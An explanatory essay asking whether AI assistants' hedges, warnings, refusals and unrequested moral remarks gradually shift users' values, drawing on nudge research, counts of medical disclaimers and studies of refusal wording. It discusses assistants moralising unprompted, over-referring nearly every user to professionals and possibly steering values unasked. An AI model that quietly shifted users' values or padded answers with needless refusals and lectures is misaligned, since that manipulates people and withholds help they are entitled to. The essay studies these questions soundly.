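# Do AI Assistants' Caveats, Refusals and Framings Change Users' Values over Time?

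## What caveats, refusals and framings are, and the argument that their effects add up

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, which a company trains on a large body of text and then trains further to make its answers useful and limit harm. The further training leads assistants to hedge, give warnings, refuse some requests and occasionally add moral remarks that nobody asked for. Any one of these is minor, but many people use the same assistant day after day, and some researchers suspect that these habits gradually change what users care about. Experiments can test whether this happens, but whether it would be wrong is a separate, ethical question.

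### One request, taken apart

Suppose someone has bought a live lobster and asks an assistant how to cook it. An invented reply might run:

> It probably needs about ten minutes in salted, boiling water, though I can't be sure without knowing its weight. It's safest to use long tongs and stand back, because the pot will spit. Boiling a lobster alive is cruel, and it is the least humane method. The most humane is to chill it and split it lengthwise with a heavy knife just before it goes in.

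A caveat is a qualification added to an answer. The hedge about certainty in the opening sentence and the safety warning in the sentence about the tongs are both caveats. So are disclaimers about the assistant's role, such as a reminder that it is no substitute for a doctor.

"Boiling a lobster alive is cruel" is moral commentary, meaning a judgement of right or wrong in an answer. It is unrequested here because the cook asked about cooking. If she had asked whether the method was cruel, the same words would have been the answer.

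Developers disagree about whether such a remark is a merit or a fault. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) describes a test called *MANTA*, which scores whether a model brings up animal welfare unprompted when a question only implies it. But *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) lists lecturing users about animal welfare unprompted as a fault, and counts answering everyday requests without moral commentary as good balance.

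The last sentence of the reply ranks the ways of killing a lobster by how humane they are. A cookbook might rank the same methods by how easy they are, or by how they affect the meat. Choosing how to rank them is an example of framing, which is the choice of words, comparisons and considerations used to present a subject. Every answer involves framing, since even a reply without the ranking would present the lobster in some way, probably as an ingredient.

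Even an answer that recommends nothing has a frame. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, give the example of someone with a better-paid job offer in another city and a partner who would rather stay. An assistant can list considerations on both sides and leave the choice open, but still spend most of its words on the career.

Framing can also convey a moral judgement without stating it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training data built in roughly this way (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or further training on example answers). The researchers generated 500 user questions about food, household pests, pets and similar topics, and had the answers rewritten so that the concern for animals would be specific, practical and "naturally integrated rather than preachy". A lobster answer in that style would probably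 drop the word "cruel" and keep the ranking. A cook who would object to the word might then use the knife without questioning the advice.

### What a refusal would look like

A refusal is a reply that does not provide what the user asked for, whether or not it gives a reason. In the lobster example, it could be as short as "I can't help with that."

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort refusals by the reason they contain, which makes a large difference to what the cook takes away. The assistant might say it can't help ("I can't judge your lobster from here"). It might cite its maker's rules ("My guidelines don't allow me to help with harming animals"), which places the responsibility with the company. Or it might object to the act itself ("Boiling an animal alive causes needless suffering"). Only this kind of refusal is also moral commentary, because it contains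 an explicit judgement of what the cook was about to do.

Li and colleagues judge whether a reply is a refusal by the help it gives, not by whether the assistant says it is refusing. Suppose a user asks how to kill and cook a lobster. If the assistant writes "I'd rather not" and then gives full instructions, it has not refused, but if it cheerfully gives a recipe for frozen lobster tails instead, it has. A reply that gives the cooking time but leaves out how to kill the lobster falls in between. A refusal can also pass judgement without criticizing the request, by suggesting something else as better: "A mushroom risotto would be a kinder dinner."

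### Informing and evaluating

A caveat can give information, such as a warning that the pot will spit, which the cook can soon check. It can also evaluate, for example by calling it cruel to boil a lobster alive. The argument about users' values concerns evaluation, but information and evaluation are often hard to separate.

Calling an act "cruel" is partly a factual claim, since nobody can be cruel to a thing that feels nothing. The London School of Economics, or LSE (2021), reported that a review by its philosophers had found strong scientific evidence that crabs, lobsters and their relatives can experience pain, distress or harm. The other part is a judgement about how much a lobster's pain should count against the wish to eat it.

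Or suppose the assistant gives only durations. UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026) summarises a letter saying that boiling can take several minutes to kill a crustacean, while splitting the body takes no more than ten seconds if the person is competent. Both figures are information, but the comparison is mainly useful to a cook who cares how long the lobster takes to die, and giving them together suggests that she should care.

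Some sentences both state a fact and make a judgment. The UK government's *Animal welfare strategy for England* promises guidance to clarify that live boiling "is not an acceptable killing method". An assistant that repeats this to a cook in England passes on a judgment, but also informs her of an official position. She may well want to know it because, according to the letter, live boiling is already unlawful. The news outlet Semafor reported the same promise under the headline *England will ban boiling lobsters alive* (2025), so the same policy can be framed as guidance on existing law or as a ban. An assistant therefore could not avoid evaluation by sticking to facts, and a rule against evaluative sentences would deprive users of some facts they need.

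### What might change in the user

An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing, such as a policy or an act. For example, the cook may come to dislike boiling lobsters alive. A value, such as fairness or liberty, is a lasting and general standard by which a person judges many things. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory underlies one of the most established questionnaires on values, similarly writes in *Understanding values* (2022) that values go beyond specific actions and situations, whereas attitudes and norms usually concern specific ones.

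He adds that people rank their values against one another. Most people would say that they care about both animals and tradition, but they differ in which they put first when the two conflict. So the cook's values have changed only if she gives more weight to concern for animals in general, so that it also affects which eggs she buys and what she thinks of hunting.

Rahman and colleagues note that a person's overall ranking of values usually changes slowly, over years, but the priorities at work in a particular judgement respond to whatever is going on at the time. A questionnaire that someone fills in straight after a chat may well measure those momentary priorities and reveal little about the overall ranking.

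A perceived norm is what a person believes others do or approve of, and it can change without the person's own attitude changing. After the US Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on gay marriage, Americans saw more public support for it than before, though their personal views had not clearly changed, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*. Similarly, the cook could conclude from the assistant's reply that people now disapprove of live boiling, and still see nothing wrong with it herself.

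Behaviour is what she does at the stove, and it need not follow from any of the rest. She may boil the lobster alive and feel bad about it, or she may use the knife because the assistant put it in the recipe.

Researchers often measure one of these and draw conclusions about another. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) called their paper *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, but their participants rated particular acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. Those ratings express attitudes by the definition above. Inferring a change in actions from a change in attitudes is no safer. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a finding that the effects of conversational AI on political attitudes and on political actions do not necessarily go together.

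Studies usually report the size of a change as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. If one group of cooks rates the wrongness of boiling animals alive at 6.4 out of 9 on average, another group rates it at 6.0, and the standard deviation is 2, then d is 0.2. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

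### The argument

The case for worrying about all this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Routine answers carry evaluative signals, and these have a consistent lean.
2. Exposure to the signals moves users towards them, at least slightly.
3. The movements last, and they add up.
4. Moving people's values in this way, unasked and unnoticed, is objectionable.
5. So assistants should limit such signals.

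None of the premises is silly, and none is obvious.

An assistant has a consistent lean if its answers tend to favour the same side across many conversations. The argument depends on such a lean, because opposing remarks might cancel out, as when an assistant calls live boiling cruel on Monday and praises a traditional lobster boil on Tuesday. A lean can also consist of word choices rather than moral remarks. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compares advice from language models with advice from an online community. The models use words like "boundaries" and "healing" at a fairly even rate whatever the topic, while the human advisers save them for certain problems. Used a thousand times, a word like "boundaries" presents life as a series of problems for therapy, even though any single use has little effect.

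Premise 2 can be true even if no caveat persuades anybody, because it requires only a shift in values, which can be too small to notice. It sounds so modest that it is easy to take for granted. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), a computer simulation of users and their assistants, assumes influence from the start, with a fixed parameter that sets how strongly each assistant pulls its user's values towards its stored record of them. This is a reasonable way to explore what would follow if assistants had such a pull, but it isn't evidence that they do.

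The argument depends most on premise 3, because how quickly the effects fade matters as much as how large each one is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each conversation moves a user by a hundredth of a standard deviation, far too little for an ordinary experiment to detect. If nothing wears off, a hundred conversations move the user by a full standard deviation, which is more than the conventional threshold for a large effect. But if a tenth of the accumulated effect wears off before each new conversation, the total never exceeds a tenth of a standard deviation, because at that level each conversation only replaces what has just been lost.

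Several researchers say that the shifts add up, or could. Teng and colleagues write that, because so many people rely on chatbots, even subtle effects can lead to large changes over time, though they say that only longer studies can show what happens over months or years. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, write that even modest shifts in individuals "could accumulate" and shape public attitudes. Both groups ran experiments with assistants that favour one side, but neither experiment tested whether the shifts add up.

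They also seem to mean different things by it. Lyu and colleagues mean a small shift in each of very many people, which could matter to a vote or a policy even if no one person ever moved far. Premise 3 is about one person moving further and further, so evidence of small shifts across many people doesn't support it.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) state the argument most carefully, in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. They imagine a user who keeps asking an assistant whether some disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so someone checking the replies one at a time would pass them all. Yet over many sessions, the assistant may make it harder for the user to consider any other explanation. They say plainly that this is a possibility to investigate, not evidence that it happens. They also point out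 that the combined effect depends on more than the number of replies, since their order can matter and a later reply can undo an earlier one.

Premise 4 is the moral one, and it depends on the words "unasked and unnoticed". Advice often aims to change minds, as the same three researchers note, and a cook who asks whether live boiling is cruel has invited an opinion. The conclusion is only that such signals should be limited, so an assistant could still warn the cook that the pot may spit.

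If premise 3 were false, some of the worry would remain. Rahman and colleagues observe that a temporary change in priorities can affect a decision that someone makes while it lasts, and the cook has to decide about the lobster tonight. But that worry would be about single decisions, and would give no reason to expect anyone's values to change over the years.

### What else might happen instead

Premises 2 and 3 have three rivals.

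The least interesting possibility is that people ignore the signals. A cook who wants to know how many minutes to cook something may have seen so many warnings and disclaimers, from assistants and on ladders and medicine packets, that she skips them and looks for the number.

People might instead resist. Psychologists call this reactance when people resist a message because they feel it threatens their freedom to choose, and a stranger's remark about cruelty in the middle of a recipe could plausibly provoke it. Lyu and colleagues give further reasons to expect resistance. People defend their moral principles because these are bound up with their core beliefs and philosophy of life. Many people also distrust advice from algorithms, perhaps especially on moral matters, where they expect an adviser to have feelings. But the same paper gives a reason to expect the opposite. People get defensive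 when they suspect a hidden motive, and they tend to think machines have none, so they may be more open to a machine's moral reasoning than to a neighbour's.

The remaining possibility is that the signals affect users at first but the effect fades. Rahman and colleagues explain how this could happen. An idea someone has just encountered comes to mind easily and influences their next judgement, but that influence weakens over time. For example, the cook might think hard about lobsters this evening but no longer be thinking about them by the weekend.

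An experiment can partly distinguish these possibilities. If people ignore the signals, a study should find no change in their views at any time. If the signals' effects fade, it should find a change right after the conversation and little or none some weeks later. If people resist, their views should move away from the assistant's side, but an average can hide this. If half the cooks move toward favoring the knife and the other half become more committed to the pot, the average barely changes, and the result looks the same as if they had all ignored the signals.

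## Hedges and warnings, and what nudge research says about them

Researchers have only begun to study the caveats of AI assistants, but they have run hundreds of experiments on nudges, a similar kind of slight influence. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term in *Nudge* (2008). They define a nudge as any feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing people's economic incentives. As an example, they imagine a school cafeteria manager who can change what children eat by rearranging the food, such as by putting carrot sticks at eye level instead of French fries. A nudge must also be "easy and cheap to avoid", so banning junk food doesn't count.

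This definition doesn't require intent. Thaler and Sunstein say that most people who arrange choices for others don't realise they are doing it, and give the example of a doctor describing treatments to a patient. A caveat that an assistant adds out of habit could therefore be a nudge. Others use the word more narrowly. *When in Doubt, Follow the Crowd?*, a paper on messages about what other people do, defines nudges as deliberate changes. That would exclude a warning that nobody at the company meant the assistant to give, although its effect on the user would be the same.

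### Is a caveat a nudge?

Some interventions are clearly nudges. One is a default, such as an employer enrolling all its staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Another is a text message reminding someone of a dentist's appointment, which gives her no new information.

Whether warning labels count as nudges depends on the definition. Sunstein (2014), in *Nudging*, lists warnings among the ten most important nudges, along with defaults, reminders and the disclosure of information. But *Nudge* has a stricter test, under which a nudge influences real people although "Econs", the perfectly rational choosers of economics textbooks, would ignore it. An Econ would ignore the order of dishes in a cafeteria line, but one who didn't know that smoking causes cancer would pay attention to a label saying so. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (2025) similarly distinguishes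 nudging from merely informing or persuading. On this view, a cigarette label is a nudge only to the extent that something other than its information, such as a gruesome photograph, influences people.

Whether a caveat is a nudge can depend on who reads it. Suppose a user describes a rash and the assistant ends its answer with "consult a doctor". If she hadn't realised that a rash like hers could be serious, the advice informs her. If she knew but had been putting it off, the advice reminds her, and so works as a nudge. If she reads it and does nothing, it isn't a nudge, because a nudge has to change behaviour.

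Hedges about certainty fit the definition of a nudge least well. Telling a cook that a lobster "probably needs about ten minutes" indicates how far to trust the number, which even a perfectly rational person, or "Econ", would want to know. Research on nudges is therefore quite relevant to warnings and referrals to professionals, but less relevant to hedges.

### How well nudges work

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies with over two million participants. They reported an average effect of d = 0.45, later corrected to 0.43, which is about midway between the conventional marks for a small and a large effect. They warned that the true figure was probably lower because of publication bias, which arises when researchers and journals are more likely to publish successes than failures. If twenty teams test a useless reminder, one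 or two may get a good result by luck, and if only those teams publish, the reminder looks useful. Luck affects small studies more, so one sign of publication bias is that small studies report bigger effects than large ones. Mertens and colleagues found this pattern in their data.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with a method that combines several ways of correcting for this bias, and the average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. For all nudges together, the data favoured neither an effect nor the absence of one, so the title does not mean that nudges were shown to have no effect. The results for particular kinds of nudge are more informative. Mertens and colleagues had sorted nudges into those that change the structure of a choice, those that supply information and those that help people carry out what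 they already intend ("assistance").

| Kind of nudge | Examples | Average d, uncorrected | Average d, corrected | Evidence on the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Defaults, changes to the range of options | 0.58 | 0.12 | Undecided |
| Information | Nutrition labels, simpler wording, comparisons with neighbours | 0.25 | 0.00 | Strong evidence of none |
| Assistance | Reminders, commitments made in advance | 0.22 | 0.01 | Moderate evidence of none |
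| All together | | 0.43 | 0.04 | Undecided |

Among the nudges that change structure, defaults have the best record. Mertens and colleagues originally reported an average effect of 0.62 for defaults, before any correction for publication bias. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (2022), Szaszi, Higney and colleagues are sceptical of nudges in general but make an exception for defaults. A likely reason is that defaults work on people who do nothing, whereas a warning works only if someone notices it, understands it and then acts. Similarly, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) cites a meta-analysis in which making healthy food easier to reach had a larger effect than nutrition labelling.

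Most caveats are among the weaker kinds of nudge. A safety warning is information, and "consult a doctor" is either information or a reminder. In the lobster reply from the previous section, the recipe itself is close to a default. If it simply says to split the lobster with a knife, a cook who follows it step by step will use the knife unless she decides otherwise. On this evidence, the recipe is more likely to change what the cook does than any warning attached to it.

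Uri, Joe and Leif (2022), in *Meaningless Means #2*, argue that averages like these are often meaningless because they combine results that can't sensibly be compared. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the sceptical reanalyses assume the true effects of nudges form a symmetrical bell curve. Most published effects are small and positive, with a long tail of larger ones. If the curve is symmetrical and centred near zero, there must also be many nudges that backfire, and since hardly any appear in print, researchers must have left them unpublished. But perhaps most nudges do almost nothing, a few do a lot, and very few backfire. The data can't show which explanation is right. Even in the sceptics' own models, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of between 0.26 and 0.44.

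This is a good objection to the claim that nudges never work, but Maier and colleagues don't make that claim. They say that some nudges may be effective even where the average effect is zero. The objection gives less support to the view that caveats work, because the calculation covers nudges of every kind. The most extreme effect in the data comes from a cafeteria where people ate more after it served bigger portions, which is weak evidence about the effect of a sentence of advice.

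Government trials avoid much of the problem of selective publication because researchers can count every trial an agency ran, whether or not it succeeded. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, which test nudges for governments. Nudges raised the share of people who took the desired step by 1.4 percentage points in these trials, compared with 8.7 points in published academic trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves.

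Fourteen in a thousand is small but not zero, and it is probably the best available estimate of what a competent nudge does in ordinary life. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a much wider set of 6,327 randomised trials, which also includes financial incentives. The average effect shrank from 0.17 to 0.06 after correction, with very strong evidence that it was above zero.

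A routine caveat might well have less effect than these nudges did, because the nudge units were trying to get people to do some particular thing, and the assistant's caveat may not be meant to get the user to do anything. But the caveat comes in answer to a question the user has just asked, and a government letter is seldom so well timed. Sunstein says that timing matters greatly for reminders because people need to be able to act on them at once. It is unclear which difference matters more.

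### What people do and what they value

All these figures measure behaviour, which can change a great deal while values stay the same. Mertens and colleagues cite a comparison of European countries in which the share of registered organ donors was nearly 60 percentage points higher where the law registers everyone who doesn't object. People in those countries were mostly registered because they hadn't filled in a form to opt out, so the gap doesn't show that they care that much more about strangers.

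Other cases are less clear. Mertens and colleagues also describe an experiment with more than 600,000 American households, in which regular letters comparing a household's energy use with that of similar neighbours cut consumption by 2 percent on average. Electricity readings alone can't show why. Some households may have come to care more about the environment, while others may have disliked being the most wasteful house on the street or learned that they were using more than they needed.

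Thaler and Sunstein meant nudges to steer people towards choices that would leave them better off "as judged by themselves", without changing what they value. There is some evidence that nudges also depend on people's existing values to work. The review *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) concludes that a nudge's success depends on whether people already wanted the option it favours, not on whether they are told about the nudge. *When in Doubt, Follow the Crowd?* similarly suggests that a small average effect may mean that a nudge works on some people and not on others, depending on their existing views. If so, an assistant's advice to "consult a doctor" mainly affects people who were already inclined to see one.

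This counts against the worry about values, though not decisively. Someone who sees a doctor whenever an assistant suggests it might, after a few years, come to think of herself as a careful person and start being careful about other things. Researchers could test for this by giving people a values questionnaire weeks after the last nudge, or by tracking choices the nudge didn't target, such as whether people who followed advice about a rash also began wearing a bicycle helmet. The meta-analyses above pooled only the behavior each nudge targeted, so they can't show whether such changes occur.

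### How often assistants add caveats

Caveats can hardly have a cumulative effect on users who rarely see them, so it matters how often they appear. The best counts concern medicine, and they seem at first to contradict each other.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times. They counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to advise. These disclaimers appeared in 26.3 percent of answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model. The average was 12.4 percent for models from 2023, 7.5 percent for 2024 and 0.97 percent for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none.

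The 2022 baseline is weak because it comes from a single model, whose disclaimer rate ranged from 80.7 percent on mental health to 0.3 percent on medication safety. Sharma and colleagues also asked models to interpret mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, and report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6 to 1.05 percent. The 1.05 percent figure is hard to reconcile with their own results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of four models from 2025, which gave disclaimers for 26 to 69 percent of images, depending on the type. The decline on written questions looks more reliable than the decline on images.

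However, Sharma and colleagues excluded "consult your physician" and similar phrases, reasoning that these don't describe the model's own limits. When researchers count such phrases, they find caveats in nearly every answer. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis (2026) gave 227 queries from real patients to four models in July 2025, and 97 percent of the 908 answers indicated that the patient should consult a professional.

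*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), the largest and most recent count, collected 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. The researchers wrote each case three times, as a clinician, a family member and the patient. By their count, 85 percent of answers recommended a professional and 11 percent contained a disclaimer that the model was unqualified. The share recommending a professional was 95 percent for patients and family members and 66 percent for clinicians. A language model did the counting and probably overcounted recommendations a little. In a sample that people also coded, it found a recommendation in 85 percent of answers, while the people found one in 74 percent.

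The 11 percent doesn't show that disclaimers are coming back after the low of 2025, because Flathers and colleagues asked only about mental health, the topic on which GPT-3.5 Turbo had disclaimed most, and counted disclaimers differently. They see no clear pattern across model families or generations, but individual models differ widely. Twenty-one of the 41 included the disclaimer in fewer than 2 percent of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus, from the Chinese company Alibaba, included it in 91 percent. By changing assistants, a user could go from seeing the disclaimer constantly to almost never seeing it, but she would find it much harder to avoid the advice to see a professional.

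### How warnings fade into the background

People who repeatedly see a warning but never see the harm it describes tend to stop noticing it. Psychologists call this habituation. It differs from disbelief, because someone who has stopped noticing a warning may still agree with it if asked. It also differs from a reaction Sunstein describes, in which people read a warning but discount it by telling themselves they will be fine.

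When an assistant refers nearly everyone to a professional, users are likely to get used to the advice and stop noticing it. Even an Econ, the perfectly rational person of economic theory, would skip it, because it adds so little information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in five mental health questions really needs a professional. The assistant gives the advice in all of those cases and in 94 percent of the others, which is about 95 percent of its answers. A user who doesn't know which group she belongs to starts with a 20 percent chance of needing help, and the advice should raise her estimate only to 21 percent.

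Patients can learn more from the wording of a referral than from the fact that they got one. Reis had a doctor and a psychologist rate the urgency of each query, and found that all four models gave stronger advice for more urgent queries, with more answers telling the patient to get help immediately. But Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Grok 3 also mostly told patients to see a professional when the raters thought online advice was enough to start with. A patient who learns to skim past "see your doctor" loses little unless she also skims past "go to the emergency department".

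Warnings specific to the subject should keep their effect better than general ones. Flathers and colleagues found that 539 of 541 answers on anxiety that mentioned a benzodiazepine, a sedative that can cause dependence, warned of dependence, set a time limit or said that the drug was not a first choice. Such warnings give patients information specific to the drug. Sunstein adds that people are far less likely to discount a warning when it comes with concrete steps for reducing the risk. Telling a cook to use long tongs gives her such a step, unlike a reminder that an AI can make mistakes.

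### When a disclaimer raises trust

A disclaimer meant to make users more cautious might also make them trust the assistant more. People often trust advisers more for admitting the limits of their knowledge, and an assistant that does the same could seem more honest, and so more believable, in everything else it says. Even a disclaimer that takes no side could therefore give extra weight to a moral remark in the same answer.

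Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, reports signs of this effect. Fifty-two people read short passages of advice on finance, medicine and what the study calls AI-generated information. Some passages had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type at the end, in bold at the end or in a banner at the top. Half the passages also contained persuasive phrases such as "experts recommend". Readers rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted each passage and how much the disclaimer had influenced them, giving 378 usable sets of ratings.

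Average trust was high, at 3.94, and the disclaimer's position made no statistically significant difference to its reported influence. In open comments, some participants took the disclaimers as a sign of honesty. One said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which made them more confident in the information. Todkar argues from this that disclaimers can produce overconfidence.

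The study is too weak to support that conclusion. It reports no comparison of trust with and without a disclaimer, so it can't show whether disclaimers raise trust. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 on average, and the most influential version, in bold at the end, reached only 3.40, so most of the score can't be an effect of the disclaimer. Todkar's suggestion that readers had grown used to banners is also poorly supported. It rests on scores among the AI passages of 3.11 for the banner and 3.12 for no disclaimer, a gap far too small to mean anything, and the experiment didn't measure habituation. Most participants had a master's degree, and none was talking to an assistant about a problem of their own.

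The idea may still be right, but some findings point the other way. Reis cites research in which people judged the same medical advice more critically when a label said that an AI had written it. An assistant that writes "I'm an AI, not a doctor" is being modest, but it is also reminding the user that it is an AI. The modesty could raise the user's trust while the reminder lowers it.

Trust is a poor stand-in for reliance, which means acting on an answer. A hedge should make users check wrong answers more often without putting them off right ones. Suppose an assistant gets 80 questions out of 100 right. If it hedges every answer, and the hedges lead a user to throw out a tenth of them at random, she avoids two mistakes on average and loses eight good answers. If it hedges mainly when it is wrong, she can throw out the same number of answers but avoid many more mistakes and lose fewer good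 answers. An experiment on hedging therefore needs a mixture of right and wrong answers, some of them hedged, and a count of how often people follow each kind. Todkar's study did not measure reliance, because its participants gave ratings and made no decisions.

### Hedges, warnings and the first two premises

Premise 1 is that routine answers carry evaluative signals with a consistent lean. A hedge about certainty, such as "probably ten minutes," usually carries no such signal because it doesn't favor any side. Hedges could create a lean if an assistant attached them mostly to one party's claims, but the lean would then come from where the assistant placed them.

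Advice to see a professional is a better candidate. Nearly every model includes it in nearly every answer to a patient, and it always encourages caution and deference to experts over managing on one's own. How cautious to be and how much to defer are partly questions of value, and someone who prizes self-reliance could reasonably answer them differently. So premise 1 is plausible for referrals, at least on health. The medical counts don't show how often assistants hedge and warn about cooking, money or the law.

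Premise 2, that exposure moves users towards the signals, is harder to defend. The nudges most similar to hedges and warnings have an average effect on behaviour of roughly zero after correction for publication bias, and even nudges that governments designed to change behaviour moved only about one or two people in a hundred. The people who change their behaviour seem to be mostly those who already wanted to. These experiments could miss the tiny shifts in values that the argument relies on, so they don't rule premise 2 out, but nudge research gives no reason to think it is true of hedges and warnings.

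## Refusals and moral remarks as signals of what is acceptable

Users notice a refusal because they don't get what they asked for, whereas they can skim past a hedge. Refusals also contain moral judgements far more often than hedges do, so they are more likely to teach people what is acceptable. Researchers have studied what refusals contain and how much people dislike them, but have done much less to test whether refusals change anyone's mind.

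### The reasons assistants give

Li and colleagues gave 200 harmful prompts, covering 14 kinds of harm, to 16 models and coded the 3,200 replies in three layers. The first layer records whether a reply provides all, part or none of the requested content. For replies that provide none, the second layer records the reason, and the third records the wording, such as whether the assistant apologises, condemns the request or offers something else.

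Suppose someone asks an assistant to write a threatening letter to a neighbour, and it replies, "I'm sorry, but I can't write that. Threatening people is wrong. Would you like help with a polite complaint?" The first layer would record a refusal, and the second would record that the reason for it is ethical. The third would record that the refusal is explicit and comes with an apology, a condemnation and an offer of an alternative.

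The models refused 77 percent of the time. They gave an ethical reason in about 70 percent of these refusals, gave no reason in 23 percent, cited the company's rules in 6 percent and claimed inability in 1 percent. Users therefore seldom read anything suggesting that the company is only protecting itself. But the models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92 percent of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92 percent.

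The 70 percent figure probably includes some refusals that make no moral judgement, because the coding counts harm and illegality as ethical reasons, and saying that something is illegal can be a plain statement of fact. Still, outright condemnation was common. Even for requests about suicide and self-harm, which models condemned less often than other requests, about 40 percent of refusals included condemnation.

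A language model did most of the coding. In a test sample, it matched the human coders on the reason for 94 percent of refusals. Agreement was lower, at 81 percent, on whether a reply implied a judgement by recommending something better, so the counts of implied judgements are less reliable.

How AI assistants refuse has changed quickly. Models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90 percent of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure had fallen to between 0 and 4 percent. None of the 16 models tested softened its refusals with hedges. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, describes refusals that open with an apology and then advise users about what is "important" and "not appropriate". Newer models seem to give the advice without the apology. According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI's refusals became more judgemental as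 the apologies disappeared, while Anthropic's were already strongly judgemental in the oldest model tested.

These findings support premise 1, that routine answers carry evaluative signals that consistently lean one way, but only for harmful requests. When an assistant refuses to explain how to stab someone, it expresses a value that nearly every user already holds. To change users' values, refusals would have to lean one way on matters where people disagree. Refusals to help people get around rules may do this. Li and colleagues mention other research in which models refused such help whether the rule was just, unjust or absurd. A user who often got these refusals might come to value obedience more. But Li and colleagues studied only the models' replies, so their work can't show how refusals affect users.

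How often people see such replies also matters. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 100,000 answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two models and pick the better answer. About 2.7 percent of the answers refused on ethical grounds. Another 1.2 percent raised an ethical concern but still answered, as when a model said that it did not encourage gambling and then supplied a betting formula. At those rates, someone who asks ten questions a day would get an ethical refusal about every four days and an ethical remark about every eight. Visitors to the site may not be typical users, but these rates are far lower than in medical answers, nearly all of which tell patients to see a professional. Users therefore have less chance to get used to moral remarks, but any effects of the remarks also have less chance to accumulate.

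### What a refusal could teach

A user who wants a day off might ask an assistant for a fake doctor's note. The assistant might reply, "I can't help with that. Faking a doctor's note is dishonest, and it can be illegal."

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two kinds of social influence. Informational influence means accepting what others say as evidence about reality, while normative influence means going along with others to meet their expectations. They asked people to judge the lengths of lines after others had given wrong answers. People who answered anonymously conformed less often than those who answered face to face, which suggests that some of the conformity came from a wish to fit in. But people who answered anonymously still made more mistakes than people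 judging alone, probably because they took the group's answers as evidence.

The refusal might teach the user that a fake note can be illegal, which could make her think worse of the idea. Or she might sense disapproval and want to avoid it. This second kind of influence should be weaker with an assistant than with a colleague, because nobody is watching and she can close the window.

She can also learn about a norm without feeling any pressure to follow it. The psychologist Robert Cialdini distinguishes what people commonly do from what they approve of. From the refusal, she learns that people disapprove of fake notes, but not whether they write them. Telling people what others do can undermine a message about what others approve of. Cialdini and colleagues tested signs at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, where visitors steal pieces of fossilised wood. Visitors stole nearly 8 percent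 of the pieces that the researchers had marked when a sign said that many others had taken wood, but less than 2 percent when it simply asked them not to take any. So an assistant that softens its refusal by saying that many people are tempted to fake a note may make faking one seem more normal.

Or the user might learn only that this assistant won't write the note. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) point out in *User preferences for large language model refusals* that refusals can affect which model people use and whether they make risky requests. If she switches assistants or stops asking, that doesn't show that she now thinks faking notes is wrong.

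An experiment could separate these possibilities by asking people whether faking a note is illegal, whether most people disapprove of it, whether they themselves think it is wrong, and whether they would ask an assistant for one again. Studies of refusals have mostly asked people what they think of the assistant instead.

### Courts and assistants

Institutions can change perceived norms. For *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017), Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck surveyed 1,063 people in five waves around the US Supreme Court's 2015 ruling. The ruling increased perceived support for gay marriage, but people's own attitudes didn't change.

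Tankard and Paluck also ran an experiment before the ruling. When they presented a favourable ruling as likely, participants became more supportive themselves and also perceived the norm as more supportive. The two results may differ because participants in the experiment gave their opinions right after being shown the court's view, while survey respondents had many other things occupying their attention. A user reading a refusal is in a similar position to the experiment's participants, but a week later is more like the survey respondents.

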